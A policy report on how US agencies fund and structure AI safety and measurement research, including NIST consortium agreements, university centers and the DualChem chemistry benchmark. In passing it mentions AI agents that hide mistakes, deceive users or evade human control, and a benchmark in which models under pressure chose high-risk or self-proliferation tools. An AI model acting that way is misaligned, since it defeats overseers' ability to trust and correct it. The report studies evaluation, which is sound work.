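General Motors and Ford founded the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP), later the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partners, in 1995. Carmakers form a separate consortium within it for each group of projects. One consortium, which included Ford, General Motors, Honda, Nissan and Toyota, worked with the US Department of Transportation on short-range radio that lets cars warn each other of a likely crash (USDOT/CAMP, *Connected Vehicle Technology Demonstration*).

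The department funded this work through cooperative agreements, though trade reporters often called them grants. Gardner Web's *DOT Plans $45 Million Grant for Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Research* described a planned award of about $45 million over five years for research on communication between cars and roadside equipment. The research was "pre-competitive", meaning firms would share the basic technology and compete later on products. The consortium was to set priorities, build prototypes, create test procedures and recommend government action.

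The department's role probably varied by project. A template from its highway agency, FHWA's *General Terms and Conditions for Awards Effective Prior to December 26, 2014*, mentions both technical guidance and close monitoring of the recipient's performance, and the 1977 law also allows both.

By 2014, NHTSA seemed close to issuing a rule on the radio technology. It had finished a year-long road trial, and its acting head compared the technology's potential to that of seat belts and airbags, as Just Auto reported. The agency estimated that the technology would cost $341 to $350 per vehicle in 2020, according to Route Fifty's *The drive toward vehicle communications picks up speed* (2014). In 2016, SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a performance standard for the radios that drew on CAMP's work. In January 2017, NHTSA proposed to require the radios in new cars.

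In 2020, the Federal Communications Commission gave more than half of the radio band reserved for the system to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, and in 2023 NHTSA withdrew its proposed rule. CAMP had produced a technical standard, but neither the carmakers nor NHTSA controlled the airwaves. CAMP also studied automated driving with NHTSA. The agency has not yet settled how to assess automated driving systems and plans to ask the public for ideas.

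### Whether carmakers slowed the work

Supporters of joint research point out that carmakers have engineers who know how to make a part survive heat, cold and years of use, and that they can fit prototypes into real cars. NHTSA has its own test center in East Liberty, Ohio, which the U.S. Department of Transportation's *AMRP FY2020-FY2021* (2020) describes as an applied research facility. But a test center can't put a sensor into production, and NHTSA needs a partner that can for its work on alcohol tests.

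Critics think the partnership gives carmakers too much control over timing. Responding to NHTSA's 2024 report, the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) said the agency seemed to be waiting for carmakers to install the technology voluntarily. Dingell and Lujan (2025), both members of Congress, complained in *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act* that the agency had missed the November 2024 deadline.

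Some of the evidence supports the critics. NHTSA's 2026 report relies partly on industry experts for the claim that no technology is ready for a mandate. Three days after the deadline passed, the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), announced a new research consortium and presented it as a way to help regulators write better rules. The consortium may do that, but more research also gives regulators another reason to wait. CAMP's planned award went further, since it paid companies to recommend what the government should do about their own products.

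It is much harder to show that carmakers deliberately slowed DADSS. Before the program began, Volpe estimated that the work could take up to 20 years, or until 2027, and ACTS now expects to license the breath sensor early that year. The funding delays also count against that claim, because most of the money was federal. A fairer criticism is that carmakers treated the project as a low priority. They could easily have paid more, and until 2021 they faced no legal threat of a rule if the sensor was late.

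There is also a dispute about whether the program was too narrow. DADSS measures only alcohol, while Section 24220 would also accept a system that recognizes impairment from a driver's behavior, for example by using a camera. MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that carmakers could add impairment detection to existing driver cameras through a software update, for as little as a few dollars per vehicle. NHTSA did examine these systems separately from DADSS. Two technical reviews it published in 2024 found no commercially available product that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and without action by the driver. Still, spending some of the $70 million on cameras might have brought them further along.

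These reviews are useful, but NHTSA, which published them, is a partner in DADSS and missed the deadline itself. An outside audit would be better evidence of whether ACTS could have moved faster.

NHTSA completed 37 rules in about three years, but complex technical research can delay rules that Congress has ordered, according to the agency's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024). Even a final rule may not settle whether a technology is ready. NHTSA issued a final rule on automatic emergency braking in 2024, and in November 2026 it proposed to move the compliance date from September 2029 to September 2031. According to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the agency's head said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected, while a safety group called the delay unnecessary.

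### Limits of the comparison with AI

Cars change slowly enough that a design that took a decade to develop can still fit the cars on sale when it is ready. DADSS engineers ran tests on their breath sensor that simulated 15 years of use. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a joint project as long as DADSS would outlast many generations of the systems it set out to test. It would have to produce methods that people can keep applying to new models.

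NHTSA can also turn research into law, and carmakers know this when they join a project. NIST has no similar power over AI models, so developers may have less reason to slow its research, but they also have less reason to take part or to accept a result they dislike.

The third difference is in how people measure harm. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher. NHTSA also runs a voluntary partnership in which carmakers study crash risk, and says it has supplied police crash records from 17 states. People can therefore debate how many lives are lost each year that an alcohol rule is delayed. Most of the harms that AI evaluations are meant to predict have no comparable count.

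The same problem affects the tests. DADSS researchers could check every sensor reading against a blood sample, but a team measuring whether an AI agent hides its mistakes has to use human graders or another model as the reference, and either can be wrong.

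## University centers for AI measurement, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 and 2024, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST set up university centers to work on AI measurement problems. The two agencies jointly support TRAILS, an institute at the University of Maryland that studies trust in AI, through a cooperative agreement. NIST also funds AIMSEC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that develops ways to test AI systems. AIMSEC's full name includes the word "cooperative", but its funding is a grant.

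### TRAILS

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) began in May 2023 with a $20 million award from NSF and NIST, according to Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI*. HigherGov's award record, *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, lists a cooperative agreement running from June 2023 to May 2028. The University of Maryland leads the institute, and its academic partners are George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell. TRAILS's *On a Mission* also lists outside participants, including the AI company Arthur AI and the research group FinRegLab.

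Only part of the $20 million for TRAILS goes to measurement. Three of its four lines of research cover public participation in AI design, tools for more transparent and robust systems, and governance. The fourth studies how people perceive AI. Its researchers use experiments and psychometrics, the methods psychologists use to measure attitudes and abilities, to assess whether people can understand and interpret an AI system. This work is useful for safety because an explanation that makes users more confident without helping them notice errors could do harm.

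NSF initially committed $2.25 million and had committed $17.19 million by September 2025, less than halfway through the five-year award. If the total is still $20 million, NSF has only about $2.8 million left to withhold, so its yearly funding decision is now a fairly weak control. NIST has even less formal power, because it contributes money to an award that NSF made. The record does not describe what either agency's staff do in the project. Any such duties would be in the program terms, which NSF sets separately for each cooperative agreement.

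TRAILS also funds smaller projects, including $750,000 in seed grants to seven teams.

A University of Maryland benchmark has been used to test the safety of Meta's Muse Spark model. *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes a benchmark with 5,874 scenarios and 6,648 tools that a model can choose from. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", in which an AI system spreads itself. Each scenario puts the model under pressure, such as a shortage of resources or a chance to gain more autonomy. Models often chose high-risk tools, even when they lacked the ability to carry out the harmful action. Muse Spark was less likely to do so than other leading models.

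The benchmark addresses a gap, because a model that is harmless only because it is incapable may become dangerous when it improves. But it is unclear whether TRAILS paid for any of it, and the university has many other AI researchers. The benchmark shouldn't count as a result of the cooperative agreement without better evidence.

### AIMSEC

In September 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced $6 million for the CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center, or AIMSEC. NIST described it as a joint center for cooperative research, but called the award a grant. The funding notice, NIST's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs* (2024), allowed either a grant or a cooperative agreement, so it doesn't show which one AIMSEC received.

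HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center* classifies NIST's award to Carnegie Mellon University as a "Project Grant". The site doesn't use that label for everything NIST funds. HigherGov's *Biomeasurement & Biomanufacturing Innovation at IBBR* lists a NIST award to the University of Maryland, made in the same month under the same assistance program, as a cooperative agreement.

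Under the 1977 law, a grant means NIST did not expect to be substantially involved, but its scientists have worked closely with the center. AIMSEC's *Measuring & Managing AI Risk* promises "a rich collaboration between NIST and CMU", and two NIST scientists are first authors on one of the papers discussed below. If NIST planned this much joint work from the start, a cooperative agreement would have been the better fit. But its scientists may have joined particular projects later, which a grant doesn't prevent.

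NIST also gave up its control over yearly funding by committing all $6 million to AIMSEC at the start of a two-year term, rather than paying for one year at a time as it usually does. This let Carnegie Mellon hire people for two years without worrying about the next payment.

At $3 million a year, the award was six times the most that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory expected to spend per year on any one project under the same notice. The laboratory's twelve awards in NIST's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs FY24 Financial Assistance Awards* totaled about $1.6 million. Two of them, for work on detecting deepfakes and other synthetic media, were worth $45,000 and $34,192.

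Carnegie Mellon planned no subawards, so NIST could deal directly with the university doing the research. AIMSEC's research director is Ramayya Krishnan, who was dean of the university's Heinz College when the center opened. The university expected AIMSEC to coordinate with several of its existing centers, including one that the Defense Department funds to help the military assess whether AI systems are trustworthy. The work plan included a taxonomy of threats to large language models, a set of attacks for testing new models, and better measures of how well a model withstands attacks in practice.

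The award's original term ended on October 1, 2026. HigherGov's record dates from October 2024, so it wouldn't include a later extension. The center was still active that autumn. According to AIMSEC, it introduced an open-source testing environment called MARS in September, and in October it planned a workshop with Microsoft Research for 120 people on evaluating AI agents. Krishnan and two colleagues also proposed a national network of accredited sites for testing software safely. Carnegie Mellon may have used the one-time extension open to most research awards or found other funding.

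AIMSEC lists 20 publications from 2025 and 2026, but the list is a poor guide to what the $6 million funded. An earlier version of the list covered work by "AIMSEC-affiliated faculty", whose papers can have other funders. AIMSEC asks authors to cite the award number when NIST funded the work, so that citation is better evidence. Two papers from May 2026 include it, and they show quite different ways of working under the award.

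### Test scenarios for banks

NIST scientists and Carnegie Mellon researchers wrote the first paper together. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that evaluations often can't be compared. If one team tests a bank's AI system on short summaries of suspicious payments and another tests a rival system on long investigations, any difference in scores could come from the tasks rather than the systems. The paper proposes a repeatable way to write test scenarios, so that other researchers can at least see where a scenario came from and what it covers.

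The team spoke with 17 experts from the US financial industry. Some worked at institutions among the five largest in the country, and others at an industry nonprofit focused on cybersecurity. Before each meeting, the experts received a worksheet with questions about an AI system's purpose, its users, the people it affects, its likely benefits and risks, and how to measure its performance. The meetings usually lasted an hour and included two to four experts from the same organization.

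The experts described six main uses:

- defending against cyberattacks
- helping software developers
- combining information about financial crime
- filing reports of suspicious activity
- writing credit memos
- supporting call center staff

The team then used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, to expand these six uses into 107 scenarios. The model first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then added users, benefits, risks and measures of success. Finally, it added a short story and a goal for "red teamers", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The team reviewed the output and adjusted the prompts at each step, and two researchers checked all the scenarios.

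The experts chose only uses that were internal to their organizations. They stressed that banks "can't get it wrong" with customers and seemed to regard uses that affect customers directly as riskier. They may also have been reluctant to discuss such uses, and the team had asked only for uses that weren't proprietary. The scenarios leave out the AI systems that deal directly with customers, where mistakes could do the most harm to the public.

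The paper doesn't test an AI system. It includes questions for judging whether a scenario is ready to use, but the team has not yet formally tested them with experts. A good next experiment would be for two teams to follow the process separately and then test the same AI systems. If the two teams' results ranked the systems differently, the process would have made the evaluations more transparent without making them comparable.

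Choong and colleagues also write that banks find it hard to link their suspicious activity reports to what law enforcement later does, a problem that better scenarios can't solve. A bank might therefore learn that an AI system writes reports faster without learning whether it helps catch criminals.

NIST is more likely to use the method because its scientists were involved. The team describes the scenarios as preparation for future evaluations, but does not report that NIST has used them in one yet.

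### Counting rare mistakes

The second paper has no NIST authors. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) look for a more efficient way to measure how often a very accurate model fails. A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time makes 1,000 mistakes in a million answers, while one that is right 99.999 percent of the time ("five nines") makes 10. A test of a few hundred questions might find no mistakes from either model.

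Random testing needs a huge sample to tell them apart. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tester wants a standard error of $\varepsilon$, the number of questions is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a failure rate of one in 100,000 and a standard error of one in a million, that comes to 10 million questions.

The researchers made about 100,000 versions of each of nine templates based on grade-school math problems by changing the names and numbers. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem several times, and the researchers counted the majority answer, which filters out many one-off errors.

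The remaining mistakes were surprisingly concentrated. On a problem about a juggler, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. On a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86 percent of Qwen's failures came when the number for cups of water in the ratio was 1. In those cases, Qwen tended to convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for.

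The method uses this pattern to find mistakes faster. It starts with random problems, finds out which names and numbers appear in the failures, and makes those more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, the sample contains far too many hard problems, so the researchers correct for that when they estimate the failure rate:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_m}{N}, \qquad w_j = \frac{u_j}{v_j}$$

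$N$ is the number of problems in the sample, and $m$ is the number the model fails. Each failed problem has a weight $w_j = u_j / v_j$, where $u_j$ is its probability under random testing and $v_j$ is its probability under the new method. If the new method makes a problem ten times as likely to appear, a failure on it counts a tenth as much.

The best result was a 156-fold reduction in the number of problems needed for an equally precise estimate. That figure depends heavily on the model, the problem and the number of answers in each vote:

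| Model and template | 4 answers per vote | 8 answers per vote | 16 answers per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 1.06 times fewer | 2.75 times fewer | 156.22 times fewer |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, template 0 | 3.68 times fewer | 6.50 times fewer | 16.41 times fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 1.12 times fewer | No saving | No saving |

On template 4, Gemini failed about 2.6 percent of the time and its mistakes were more spread out, so the method had little pattern to use. The figures are counts of problems, not answers, so a vote with 16 answers still costs more per problem than a vote with four. To save money, the researchers drew repeatedly from a stored set of 16 to 40 answers per problem instead of running the models again each time.

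The method distinguished between models that looked equally good. On template 0, with 16 answers per vote, all three models were more than 99.9 percent accurate, but Qwen failed 0.0614 percent of the time, compared with 0.0328 percent for Gemini and 0.0254 percent for gpt-oss-20b. That difference would matter to a company handling millions of requests.

Despite its title, the paper demonstrates the method mostly at failure rates between about 0.01 and 0.1 percent, which is closer to three or four nines than five. The method also needs some observed failures to guide its search. The math problems all have known answers, so a computer can mark the responses. Applying the method to something like an agent's honesty would first require a reliable way to mark each response, and a grader's own error rate could easily be higher than the failure rate being measured.

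NIST's AIMSEC award funded one of the paper's four authors, Vashisth Tiwari, and the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence funded the lead author, Eungyeup Kim. Kim and colleagues don't report that NIST has used the method.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and its private donors

NSF took a different approach with *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a program it ran with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The program invited universities and nonprofits to propose ways to make AI systems safe even in unexpected conditions. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 standard grants, each worth up to $1.5 million and lasting up to four years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total.

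Applicants had to describe in plain English what "safe" meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would stay safe, and explain how they would test this. NSF excluded projects that improved safety only as a side effect of better performance. It also excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers, which is a large part of AIMSEC's plan.

The donors could observe NSF's review process and read the proposals and anonymized reviewer comments, but NSF made the decisions. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. NSF agreed to share the researchers' annual and final reports with both donors.

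This arrangement gives funders less influence than carmakers had over the alcohol sensor project, in which the industry's own nonprofit held the award and managed the work. Open Philanthropy also gave its money to NSF rather than to individual projects, so a donor could not simply cut off a team whose findings it disliked. NSF barred applicants from promising contributions of their own, so they did not risk a partner backing out.

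Because NSF used grants, the program didn't call for its staff to help design the research. The staff picked the projects, organized annual meetings and read the reports. Federal staff would be more involved under a cooperative agreement, which private donors could also help pay for without becoming more involved themselves.

NSF chose which projects the donors' money would fund, and a donor worried mainly about advanced AI would probably have chosen a different mix. Open Philanthropy made its grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. In the first round, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, only two of which focused mainly on generative AI. In one, Harvard researchers sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behavior. In the other, researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois worked on checking and enforcing safety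 limits on what AI systems generate. Many of the other projects dealt with robots, self-driving cars, power grids or other autonomous systems, though some of those methods may carry over to language models.

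## The AI Safety Institute Consortium and research agreements without federal money, 2023 to 2026

NIST's AI consortium, its largest group of outside partners on AI, gets no federal money for the work. More than 280 organizations have joined since 2023, most by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory can't pay its partner. People often confuse CRADAs with cooperative agreements because the names are similar, though NIST sometimes uses "collaborative" instead of "cooperative."

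NIST can decline to fund the next year of a cooperative agreement. It has no payment to withhold under a CRADA, so it depends on partners wanting something else, such as early influence over a standard or regular contact with government scientists.

### From safety consortium to AI consortium

NIST invited organizations to join the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023. Its notice in the Federal Register (2023) asked for letters of interest and gave December 4 as the earliest starting date. On February 8, 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium, which had more than 200 members, including AI developers, hardware makers, universities, civil society groups, and state and local governments. According to NIST, their work would include guidelines for attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, for evaluating capabilities, and for watermarking, which marks AI-generated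 content so that others can identify it. These tasks came from President Biden's executive order on AI.

On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. NIST now wants it to focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and its aims include promoting American AI technology. Existing members didn't have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. In its July *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests the consortium had been fairly quiet before then.

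The renamed consortium has six task groups:

- **AI TEVV Zero Draft** works on a draft standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), or checking that an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
- **Annotation for AI Risks & Validity** helps build a tool kit for ARIA, NIST's program for assessing the risks and effects of AI.
- **AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods** looks for gaps in evaluation science and ranks them.
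- **BENGAL** works with IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models.
- **AI Documentation Cards** writes templates for describing datasets, models, whole AI systems and tests.
- **Chemical and Biological Security** shares ways to measure AI's effect on those risks. NIST is restarting it from the old consortium.

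Safety research has therefore continued even though the word "safety" is no longer in the name. But no group deals mainly with AI agents that deceive their users or evade human control, unless the evaluation methods group takes that up.

### What a member agrees to

Only organizations, including foreign ones, can join the consortium. NIST screens every applicant and selects from complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. An organization that can't legally sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) may be able to join under a separate agreement.

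Members contribute expertise, products, data or AI models, and they pay for their own researchers and computing. NIST has reportedly charged an annual fee of $1,000, though no fee appears in its 2026 announcement or FAQs. Even if all 280 organizations paid, NIST would collect only $280,000 a year.

The law requires a CRADA to cover specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. Most of the consortium's research topics come from its task groups. Each member must name a principal investigator and everyone else who will contribute, even colleagues who help informally and never meet anyone from NIST. A new team member can't start until NIST returns a signed amendment naming them. This is a lot of paperwork for an unpaid project, especially at companies where researchers change jobs often.

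A CRADA protects confidentiality better than a funded award does. NIST can't disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that a partner supplies during the research. It can also protect new results for up to five years, even from Freedom of Information Act requests, if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. This would suit researchers who need to keep their test questions private. Sharing secrets with a consortium is riskier, though, because a member also has to trust the other members, some of which are its competitors.

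The rules on public statements are much stricter. The 2026 amendment gives members a short text they may use to describe their role. It says they are working with NIST on a new measurement science, and that NIST does not endorse products or evaluate commercial ones under the consortium. Members shouldn't say anything more about the consortium, and NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" if they do. They may repost news about the consortium only if NIST published that news first.

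Members that plan to publish an "external piece", such as an op-ed, should send NIST the draft to "review and clear". NIST presumably means articles about the consortium, but it doesn't say so. A university that wanted to criticize NIST's evaluation methods would have good reason to ask, before joining, whether the rule covers that. NIST claims more control over what some members say, without paying them, than it had over the disputed grading study in the earlier example, which it paid for but could not veto.

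The CRADA statute also covers inventions. If a member's employees invent something without NIST's help, the member can keep it, and normally gives the government a free license to use it. If a NIST employee contributes, NIST must give the member the option of an exclusive license in a field they agreed on beforehand. Several members would have to divide those rights, which could be very awkward with 280 of them. But the consortium mostly produces documents and test methods, few of which are likely to lead to patents.

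The statute sets no notice period for leaving, but federal laboratories' CRADAs commonly let either side withdraw with written notice, often 30 days. A member can therefore leave much more easily than a five-year award recipient, which would lose its remaining funding.

NIST has firm control over who joins the consortium and how members describe it, but little over how much work they do. It can't make a company lend it a model or assign a statistician to a task group for six months unless the company has agreed to. If the company broke that agreement, NIST's main practical remedy would be to end its membership, which would mean losing the company's help altogether.

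### How a zero draft becomes a standard

The consortium also contributes to "zero drafts", which are NIST's attempt to speed up AI standards. Reaching agreement in a standards body can take a long time, and the process tends to leave out people who don't normally attend such meetings. With a zero draft, NIST collects views from a wider group and writes a thorough first version. It then gives that version to a standards body, which can change it. (NIST also pays one standards body, ASTM International, through a cooperative agreement.)

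In 2025, NIST proposed four topics and chose two of them, testing and the documentation of datasets and models. The documentation draft is further along. It is meant to get developers to describe their models consistently, so that a hospital comparing two models, for example, could find the same kinds of information about each.

On September 12, 2025, NIST released an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, recorded a comment period of about five weeks. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, collected suggestions for the project. Participants wanted plain-language examples and filled-in templates, because a company can disclose information that most readers can't interpret. They also wanted NIST to test the templates with businesses outside the technology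 sector.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had a more basic objection, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The draft covered datasets and models but left out whole AI systems, including their user interfaces and parts from other companies. The group argued that many of the most serious risks come from how these parts interact. The objection is strong because a model that only answers questions can do much less damage than the same model with access to a company's email and payment accounts, and a description of the model alone would miss that difference.

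In July 2026, NIST published a full draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, which lists the fields that a public document about a model or dataset should or could include. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that the templates could especially help organizations that lack the resources to develop their own. The draft still excludes whole systems, but the consortium's documentation group covers them and could eventually fill the gap.

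It is hard to tell how much of the text came from consortium members. In his slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, lists four sources of input, which are the consortium, email, listening sessions that outside groups organize, and a working group that coordinates AI standards. Anyone can send an email, so an organization didn't need to sign a CRADA to influence the draft.

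Comments closed on September 16, and NIST said that the next revision might be the last. By early December there was no sign that it had released one or sent the draft to a standards body. The 2025 outline named INCITS/AI as the first destination. This committee, led by the private sector, represents the United States on the AI subcommittee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC.

NIST took about ten months to turn an outline into a full draft, and the formal standards process has not begun. The project will save time only if the standards bodies accept most of the text. The testing draft is further behind, and NIST has published only an outline of it so far. It will give organizations a general framework for planning tests but won't recommend specific methods, so a laboratory that wanted to measure whether AI helps people make chemical weapons would still have to find methods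 elsewhere.

### Agreements with individual partners

NIST's AI center, now called CAISSI, also makes separate agreements with companies and nonprofits. Their legal forms vary:

| Partner | Date | Legal form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024 | Memorandums of understanding | Testing models before and after release |
| Scale AI | February 2025 | CRADA | Building evaluations, starting with chemistry |
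| OpenMined | March 2026 | CRADA | Testing AI while keeping data and models private |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Not public | Testing models before and after release, and other research |

A memorandum of understanding usually records what two sides intend to do without creating legally enforceable duties. When the 2024 agreements were announced, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the institute would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment" (Campus Technology, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024).

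By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. This matters because a model that refuses dangerous questions may still be able to answer them, and users sometimes find ways around the refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings.

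The number of evaluations doesn't show how long the testers had with each model or whether the developer changed anything afterward. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, so the developer decides what to do about a bad result. The government can also revise its commitments, as the center did when it renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

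The agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software, addresses the problem that developers may not want to hand over their models for such tests and testers may not want to hand over their questions. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets a data owner keep files on its own computers. An outside researcher writes code to analyze the files, the owner approves and runs the code, and the researcher receives only the result. The center plans to study how to run rigorous evaluations when the data, the model or the test itself has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

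If this works, it could also let outsiders check government evaluations without seeing the secret questions. But someone would still need to verify that the model on the developer's computers was the one the public would use.

### DualChem

Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI systems, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its CRADA, on October 28, 2026. It tests how models handle "dual-use" chemistry, knowledge that could help either legitimate researchers or people planning harm. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI and other government experts then helped decide what the questions should cover.

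The benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesizing molecules, purifying the product and checking the result. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The questions are ambiguous, like one from a student whose experiment keeps failing, whereas many older safety tests ask for something openly harmful.

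Scale tested more than 30 leading models. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, reports these approximate results:

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the models | 50 percent |
| Best models | 67 percent |
| People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, without AI | 32 percent |
| People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, with AI | 48 percent |

AI raised the participants' scores by about half. This is evidence that models can give useful help with this kind of chemistry, but it is weaker evidence that they would help complete beginners, because the participants had all studied the subject. With AI, participants did about as well as the average model did alone, so some may simply have copied the model's answers. If so, the experiment measured access to those answers more than any improvement in people's own work. Answering questions correctly is also very different from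 making a dangerous chemical in a laboratory.

DualChem also found that models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it anyway. This isn't always a mistake, because a chemistry tool that refused every ambiguous question would be useless to honest chemists. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that the researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. That is more worrying than how many questions the models answered, because it suggests that they weren't weighing risks against benefits.

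Models were also poor at judging how serious a risk was, and their ratings matched the experts' only weakly. It would help to know how closely the experts agreed with one another, because a model can't match all of them if chemists often disagree about which questions are dangerous.

Scale keeps the test data private so that models can't learn the answers in advance, but this also prevents other researchers from checking the questions for errors or bias toward certain models. CAISI could help by having independent chemists review a sample of the questions in confidence.

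The CRADA also avoided a legal problem. If NIST had paid Scale to build a test for the government's own use, on a subject the government had chosen, it would probably have been making a purchase, which requires a contract. Instead, Scale covered its own costs. The company has a commercial interest in the work because it sells testing services to governments. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that Scale could build similar tests in any field the government cared about.

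### Access to models, and dependence on volunteers

The best argument for unpaid agreements is that they give NIST access it would struggle to buy. A research grant of a few million dollars gives a leading AI company little reason to show the government its unreleased models. The company may still share them because it wants early warning of dangerous abilities, or because customers and officials will trust a model more after a government test. Evaluators could still find problems after the public release, but the developer would have less time to fix them before anyone misused the model.

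Unpaid agreements are also quick to set up because NIST doesn't need an appropriation for its partners, a funding notice or reviewers to rank proposals. NIST can work with hundreds of organizations at once. But the research itself is not necessarily faster. DualChem came out 20 months after Scale and the center announced their partnership, and by then developers had replaced most of the models that were current at the start.

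The main objection is that NIST can study only what its partners volunteer. If a developer sends a model two days before its release, evaluators have only that long to test it. If no company wants to pay for a study of how often human graders miss an AI agent's mistakes, the consortium may describe the problem well but never run the experiment. Scale could afford to hire chemists because the work might bring in customers. A university laboratory or a small nonprofit may have equally good ideas but no money to staff unpaid projects, so large companies are likely to have more influence over the consortium's work than their expertise justifies.

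Paying partners would remove only some of this dependence on developers. A university with a $5 million cooperative agreement would still need developers to provide unreleased models, which NIST has no power to demand. But the money would let the university choose a question that no company wanted to fund, hire people for several years and publish an answer that the developers disliked. NIST could sensibly use unpaid agreements to get access to models and funded awards to develop the tests, especially for the slow and expensive work of checking whether a test measures what its designers intended.

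## Funding a standards body: the ASTM center, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, NIST announced a $15 million cooperative agreement with ASTM International, a nonprofit whose committees write technical standards for products from drones to swimming pool alarms. The money pays for a center that helps American companies and researchers take part in international standards work on new technologies, including AI. The center started in January 2025 as the Standardization Center of Excellence and took the name Advancing Standardization for Critical and Emerging Technologies (ASCET) that May.

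Under this award, the government supports standards but does not write them. Government agencies are one of many groups that take part in developing standards, according to NIST's slide deck *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026).

Congress authorized this kind of spending in section 10245 of a research law it passed in 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act. The section lets NIST support private companies' work on international standards and train more people to take part. Leaman (2025), in *Center of Excellence for Advancing Standardization for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, told colleagues that the center would give NIST tools that save staff time and a stronger case for its own programs, among other benefits. Under the 1977 law, such side benefits don't turn the award into a purchase.

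### The payment schedule

In its *Notice of Funding Opportunity for Standardization Center of Excellence* (2024), NIST offered up to $6 million for the first two years and up to $3 million a year for three more. The later payments depend on appropriations and a satisfactory annual review. HigherGov's record of the award, last updated in October 2024, shows that NIST committed the full $6 million at the start. The record lists no money from ASTM or its partners, although NIST had encouraged applicants to contribute.

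NIST has therefore had little financial leverage so far. It could review ASCET's work after the first year, but by then it had already committed the second year's money. Its first real funding decision is about the third year, which begins January 1, 2027. At that point NIST will still control $9 million, or 60 percent of the total, and this will fall to $6 million a year later and $3 million the year after that.

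After an independent review, NIST may fund ASCET for up to five more years without a new competition. This gives ASTM a reason to keep NIST satisfied even in 2029, so NIST won't necessarily run out of leverage in the last year, as it did in the hypothetical $5 million project. Without a competition, though, another organization with a better plan might not get a chance to bid.

ASTM has more than 12,000 standards and an established business, so losing the award would hurt ASCET much more than ASTM. NIST asked applicants how the center would support itself after the award ended, and the answer was worth up to 10 of the 100 points in the competition. The closer ASTM comes to making the center self-supporting, the less NIST's yearly decision will matter.

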